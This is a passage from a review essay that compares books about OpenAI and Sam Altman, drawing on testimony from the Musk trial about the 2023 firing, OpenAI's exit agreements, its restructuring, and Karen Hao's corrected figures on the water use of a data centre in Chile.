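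The deposition also exposed a weakness in the board's case. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had also repeated her claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, which she had heard from another OpenAI executive. He did not check with any of the people concerned because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Murati had, to a large extent, persuaded Sutskever, whereas Hagey's account makes it look as if the two senior executives reached the same view independently.

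Murati later swore in a recorded deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from safety review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Her account of what he told her is first-hand, so it supports the GPT-4 Turbo story much more strongly than Sutskever's memo could.

It is less clear that Murati wanted Altman gone. Transformer's reviewer takes *The Optimist* to show that she and Sutskever instigated the firing. But she said in court that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, although he was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Both accounts may be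 right if she hoped the board would restrain Altman and Sutskever hoped it would fire him. That would also help explain why she changed sides so quickly.

Other testimony was close to Hagey's account. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner on a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about how ChatGPT was released. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. Musk's lawyers argued much as Hagey does, using criticism from earlier in Altman's career against him (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

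Several of these witnesses had reasons to dislike Altman, and some now compete with him. Sutskever has his own AI company, but he still owned part of OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. So he had some financial reason to go easy on the company, but he stood by the memo's main charge.

The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026, shortly before the trial. It drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, and described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei's memos matter most here because he left OpenAI more than two years before the firing, so his complaints do not depend on Murati's screenshots. He is now a rival, but he wrote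 the memos while working at OpenAI.

### Was it about trust or safety?

Hagey opens her article with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman that effective altruists have taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" will destroy it. Mowshowitz thinks this was a terrible opening, because the rest of the article shows Thiel was wrong. In his view, the directors fired Altman for ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, above all for lying to one director about another to get rid of a third. He calls the story that the firing was a coup by safety advocates false, blames Altman's allies for much of its spread, and says the people who pushed it often exploited effective altruism's bad press.

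Sutskever's deposition supports him. Sutskever found Toner's article, which praised OpenAI's safety-minded offshoot Anthropic, "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point he supported removing her from the board. A leader of a safety revolt would presumably have liked the article. When the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, Sutskever was "very unhappy about it".

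The case on the other side begins with the disputed statements about the three GPT-4 features, the India test and the review of GPT-4 Turbo, which all concerned safety checks. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to the firing. Sutskever described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. He remembered the other directors being much more open to the Anthropic merger than he was, and Toner telling executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with the mission.

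Mowshowitz is right that the board did not fire Altman over a dangerous model. Nobody in Hagey's account tells the board that GPT-4 Turbo is about to hurt anyone, and Mowshowitz thinks it was "not crazy" to skip the review. Any company might well fire a chief executive who hid his ownership of a fund and lied to directors about each other. But "ordinary" is the wrong word for the statements about safety checks, because the outside directors depended on Altman to tell them which checks had taken place. If what he told them was wrong, they could not oversee safety, whether or not the model was harmless.

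David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point at the trial. He said a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming its version of the facts, but the argument about what a board needs to know doesn't depend on his fee or that assumption.

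### OpenAI's structure after the book

Hagey judged OpenAI's structure to be unstable and doubted that investors would be comfortable putting billions into a company whose board could ignore their interests. She was right that the structure would not last. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, but much of that money depended on a restructuring. The company completed its for-profit conversion that October (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*), five months after Hagey's book came out. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and was on course for a huge stock market flotation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

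OpenAI's lawyers valued the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. He replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. He thought the nonprofit had given up a lot of value, in the 2025 change and in an earlier deal with Microsoft, without properly assessing what it got in return.

Money may be the wrong measure. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had broken up its AGI Readiness team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work, though she agreed under questioning that its approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's AI company.

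OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit is still in control, which Musk's lawyers disputed in court. Altman used to say it was important that the board could fire him. Mowshowitz thinks that power means very little in practice now, and the events of 2023 suggest it did not mean much then. The old board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff work for anyone else, a problem that a new legal structure would not have solved.

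### Did the biography come too soon?

Ian Haworth's review in the Washington Free Beacon, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, praises Hagey's research but calls the book an extended newspaper profile that cashes in on a fashionable subject. Hagey had co-written a profile of Altman for the *Journal* in 2023. Altman, who turned 40 a month before publication, also objected, calling a biography "a decade or two premature". He thought it unfair to credit one person with the work of many.

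Haworth has a point, since the restructuring, the New Yorker investigation and the trial all came within a year of publication, and a biographer who had waited could have used them. But people forget things in a decade or two, and only two years after the firing, Sutskever could not remember which directors had left the board or why. Hagey's early reporting also gave the lawyers an account to test when they questioned him about the firing, with her article as Exhibit 20.

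## From May 2025: reviews that set the books beside Karen Hao's Empire of AI

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* covers many of the same events as Hagey's biography, and several publications reviewed the two together. The reviewers largely agreed about Altman but disagreed about Hao's bigger claim that his company and its rivals are empires.

### What Hao argues

Hao's empire thesis is that AI companies extract labour, data and resources as colonial empires did. In MIT Technology Review's account of her reasoning, European empires took resources that were not theirs and made conquered people mine, grow and refine them. Hao thinks AI companies now do much the same with other people's writing and art, cheap labour, water and minerals, and that the wealth goes to people who were already rich.

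She traces this appetite to "scaling laws", an idea that OpenAI popularised, as Andrew Deck explains in *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025), a favourable review for The Nation. These laws hold that a model gets predictably better as its size, training data and training computing power increase. A company that believes this will always want more data and chips, and then more land, electricity and water for data centres. Hao reports that Altman at times phoned Microsoft's chief executive every day to ask for more computing power.

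Much of Hao's evidence comes from people far from San Francisco. In Kenya she met Mophat Okinyi, who worked for Sama, a contractor helping OpenAI build a filter for toxic text. He had to review 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month, including the most extreme text OpenAI's researchers could get their models to write. He earned less than $13 a day and fell into a depression. In Colombia she profiled a refugee who labelled training data for pennies on gig-work platforms. In Chile she spent time with activists fighting a Google data centre that would draw on the public drinking water during a long drought.

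Hao also denies that any of this had to happen. She calls AI's present course "the culmination of thousands of subjective choices" by people with the power to make them, as quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. Her favourite alternative is a small language model that Māori people in New Zealand built to help save their language. They trained it on recordings from volunteers and needed only two graphics processors, while OpenAI uses thousands. The example shows that people can build useful AI without exploiting anyone, though not that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT the same way, which Hao doesn't claim. She rejects the belief that AI's broad benefits can only come from giant models.

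### What the joint reviews made of the two books

| Review | Hagey's *The Optimist* | Hao's *Empire of AI* | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer's *Book review* | The better book, with a tighter focus | Exemplary reporting, but scattered and often flimsy arguments | Hao's comparisons with slavery and colonialism |
| The Economist | The authorised version, but no hagiography | More bite, because OpenAI kept her at a distance | Hao goes too far in likening the labs to colonial empires |
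| MIT Technology Review | The more conventional business biography, very readable and full of scoops | Powerful, with big ideas as well as great reporting | None of substance to either book |

MIT Technology Review warned readers that it was biased in Hao's favour. She used to work there and still contributes. One chapter grew out of her reporting for the magazine, and she credits a series she wrote for it with laying the groundwork for the book's thesis and title. Transformer covers AI policy and takes catastrophic risk seriously, so it was likely to mind that Hao doesn't. The Economist was founded to campaign for free trade, so it was unlikely to welcome a book that treats a global supply chain as plunder.

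The legal scholar Tim Wu reviewed Hao's *Empire of AI* and Hagey's *The Optimist* for *The New York Times*, and both publishers have advertised their books with his words "excellent and deeply reported". The phrase appears under Wu's name on the British paperback listing for *Empire of AI*, and the review site Book Marks attaches it to *The Optimist*. On the German bookseller's site Schweitzer Online, Hagey's publisher gives a longer extract that includes "[An] excellent and deeply reported book". The square brackets show that Wu's wording was changed, so he was most likely praising the two books together, in the plural.

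Wu's other remarks do distinguish Hagey's book from Hao's. He called Hagey's critical, although she wrote it with Altman's cooperation, and thought it showed "how thoroughly Altman outfoxed his patron", Elon Musk. He called Hao's "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley", a line that Hendrix quotes.

### Does access soften a book?

After Hao published a critical profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review, the company refused to speak to her for three years, according to Deck. While she was working on Empire of AI, OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees at headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. Other journalists could conclude that criticism might lose them access, so the worry about access extends to what writers leave out to keep it.

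Transformer's reviewer found that Hao corroborates, and often expands on, virtually everything in *The Optimist*, and Hagey's account of the firing is about as damaging to Altman as anything Hao wrote. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who turned against the company, predicted in a blurb that Hao's book might become "Exhibit A for the plaintiffs" in some future lawsuit, but in Musk's lawsuit the lawyers used Hagey's article instead.

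Access seems to have had more effect on how Hagey interprets what she found. The Economist complained that she explains away some of Altman's behaviour as a dislike of conflict or the ordinary haste of Silicon Valley, and that she appears to think the quest for superintelligent AI justifies the means. That is a little harsh, since a former colleague first offered the explanation that Altman dislikes conflict, and it may be correct. But Hagey spent hours with Altman, who is charming, and with his friends, so she heard more of these explanations than Hao did.

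### The exit agreements

The difference is clearest in how the two writers handle OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, days after Sutskever and another leader of OpenAI's safety research had resigned, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

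Altman answered on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said that he had not known about the provision, that it should never have been in the company's documents, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promise.

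The agreements mattered beyond pay because people who have just left a lab are often the only ones both able and willing to say whether it is keeping its safety promises. Olson, Hagey and Hao all relied on such people. Olson finished her text in March 2024, while the agreements were still in force, and some of the OpenAI staff she might have wanted to quote could have lost a lot of money by talking. Hagey and Hao had another year to work on their books.

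Transformer's reviewer prefers Hagey's *The Optimist* overall but calls it "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word", especially on this affair, and credits Hao with showing that it was another example of Altman lying. The criticism matters because the dispute is about what Altman knew. He is both the main witness and the person with the most to lose from the answer, so a biographer needs more than his explanation.

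Hao's conclusion goes further than the papers do. Chief executives often sign documents that lawyers drafted and they have barely read, so the signature proves only that Altman could have known about the clause. Still, he signed papers granting that power a year before he denied knowing about it. Given what Murati and the Loopt managers said about him, Hao's reading is more likely.

### One man, money or a whole industry

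The joint reviews do not discuss Olson's *Supremacy*, which had come out eight months earlier, but it is relevant because it gives a third answer to who is to blame. Hagey largely blames Altman's character, while Olson blames the pull of companies rich enough to pay for the computers. Hao blames the whole industry, including the heads of rival firms, whom she sees as caught up in the same struggle for power.

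DeepMind is a good test of the first explanation. Hassabis doesn't have Altman's reputation for deceiving colleagues, and he asked for safeguards before he sold his company, yet his lab also ended up under the full control of a technology giant. So Altman's character can't be the main reason the labs' early plans failed. It explains much better why OpenAI's directors stopped believing what they heard.

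Olson and Hao disagree about how much choice the builders of AI had. Olson endorsed *Empire of AI*, calling it "an epic exposé" that shows "how much of the AI boom runs on secrecy". A blurb is as much a favour as a judgement, but this one shows where the two differ. Olson writes that the builders of AI had dreamed of utopia and "got swept up in a race to build empires instead". Hao would hardly put it like that. Olson's book describes people being swept up, with neither founder meaning any harm, whereas Hao's describes them deciding, thousands of times over, to make the models bigger.

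Hao's view creates a problem for her own thesis, though. If a few people's decisions set the course of AI, it matters a lot who those people are, and Hagey was right to spend a whole book on one of them. But if any company in OpenAI's position would have behaved as an empire, those decisions mattered less than Hao says. She could reply that OpenAI made the choice first and left its rivals little option but to follow. That fits Google, which, as MIT Technology Review notes, dropped its caution about chatbots to catch up with OpenAI.

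Deck admires the book but notes that Hao spends little time comparing OpenAI with other recent technology companies. Facebook also expanded across the world faster than it could protect its users, and Deck mentions its part in the violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia. That comparison may be more useful than the one with colonial empires, because it involves the same kind of company, the same investors and often the same countries, and regulators can use it.

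Transformer's reviewer finds the colonial comparison distasteful and thinks it risks trivialising slavery and conquest. The reviewer objects, among other passages, to one about the cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from seeds and which, Hao writes, "only served to intensify slavery". The reviewer also disputes her economics. Hao draws on *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that technological revolutions tend to make life worse for people without power. The reviewer replies that over time technology has raised life expectancy and living standards in all parts of society. Both statements can be true if "over time" means several generations, but gains that slow would be little comfort to Okinyi.

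The comparison of AI companies to empires is strongest for data, since the companies copied people's work without asking. It is weaker for labour, because the workers were paid terribly but could leave, and weaker still for water, because companies need permits and sometimes lose in court.

### Extinction as a distraction

Hao sees the "doomers" and the "boomers", who want to speed up AI's development, as two sides of the same coin. The Economist agrees, explaining that both groups are trying to push machine intelligence as far as they can, although the doomers warn of "fire and brimstone" and the boomers promise "visions of heaven". Both make the technology sound almost supernaturally powerful and the people building it indispensable.

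Hao's comparison fairly describes the people who run AI labs, and Anthropic is the obvious example. But it leaves out the people who take the danger most seriously, the doomers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky who want the labs to stop. They would gain nothing from a bigger model, which would only worry them more.

Transformer's reviewer has two further objections. Hao argues that the whole idea of AGI is absurd because nobody can define intelligence properly, but OpenAI's definition is about how well a machine does people's jobs, which one can check without settling what intelligence is. This objection seems right. The reviewer also says that Hao dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative, "as though risks shouldn't be addressed until they're on our doorstep". Hao's defenders can reply that attention is limited. Deck thinks her book shows that people should stop discussing AI safety in terms of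 hypotheticals, because the harms have already arrived.

But the harms in Kenya have no bearing on whether a future system might escape human control. Someone could accept all of Hao's reporting and still think there was a one in ten chance of disaster. To show that the risk is a distraction, Hao would need to show either that it is very small or that work on it takes money and attention away from people like Okinyi. Olson at least tries to show the latter, citing how much more donors gave to long-term AI questions than to the study of present harms. She shares Hao's priorities here, and both writers are better at describing present harms than at explaining why so many researchers also fear future ones.

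Okinyi's case complicates the division between the two kinds of harm. The filter he worked on was a safety measure, meant to keep ChatGPT from producing violent and abusive text. OpenAI made ChatGPT safer for users by having workers in Nairobi read the worst of this kind of text first. Transformer's reviewer, who has little patience with Hao's arguments, thinks she is at her best when writing about these workers.

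### The Chilean water figure

Hao wrongly claimed, in *Empire of AI* and in her interview with Hendrix, that the Google data centre in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), the blogger Andy Masley pointed out that her figures would leave each resident with about a fifth of a litre a day, less than people need to drink to survive. Masley suspected that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger.

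Hao (2025) confirmed this in December. She had relied on a Chilean government document that printed "litros" where it meant cubic metres. She took full responsibility, thanked Masley, and accepted that checking the numbers against common sense would have caught the error. With the right units, residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The figure in Google's application was 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, about 4.5% more. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

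Masley also complained that 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, not what it would normally use. A Google site in Oregon with a similar limit used about a fifth of it. From this, Masley estimated that the Chilean centre would have added about 3 per cent to demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. (Masley made an error converting the daily figure to a yearly one, but the answer still rounds to 3 per cent.) Hao kept the maximum, arguing that researchers don't agree on what discount to apply and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it requested 48 per cent more for three data centres.

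Her new wording is accurate because "could" correctly describes a maximum. It will still mislead many readers, because the calculation assumes the centre runs at its limit every second of the year, while the figure for residents is what they actually used. She could have given the maximum and added what similar sites use. Nobody can check the estimate in Cerrillos, because Google halted the project in 2024 after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, as WIRED (2025) reported.

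Hao also corrected a worldwide forecast. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That was the researchers' figure for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. Their figure for consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large. Hao now refers to water use and explains that some of it goes into generating electricity.

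WIRED noted that Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, and Hao's book portrays effective altruists unfavourably. His affiliation has no bearing on the arithmetic, and he later praised Hao for being direct and fixing both errors. The two still disagree about the significance of the water use. Masley thinks that if a country is simply trading some water for a taxable business, Hao's chapter on plunder loses its point. Experts who spoke to WIRED were more cautious. Fengqi You of Cornell University said that water for data centres was not a nationwide crisis in the United States but would be "a big problem" in places already short of it. Santiago, which has been in drought for nearly fifteen years, is one such place.

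Hao's better evidence from South America is about secrecy. Deck recounts that in Uruguay, the researcher Daniel Pena had to sue the environment ministry to find out how much water a proposed Google data centre would use. He won in 2023. Masley estimates the amount at only about 0.3 per cent of the municipal supply, but people who have to go to court to learn it have good reason to distrust the company.

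The mistake did little harm to the book's reputation. The National Book Critics Circle (2026) gave it the nonfiction award in March, three months after the correction. Hao's page on *Empire of AI* also lists a *Los Angeles Times* book award, the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism, a Whiting Award and the Porchlight Business Book Award. The Economist named the book one of the best of the year, though it thought the colonial comparison went too far. Christoph Irmscher, who chaired the critics' nonfiction committee, called it "a gripping tale in which there are no heroes, not even tragic ones". The founders in Olson's book come close to being tragic heroes, because they meant well and lost control of what they made. In his citation, Irmscher also praises Hao for showing the industry's reliance on "networks of exploitative labor" but doesn't mention water.
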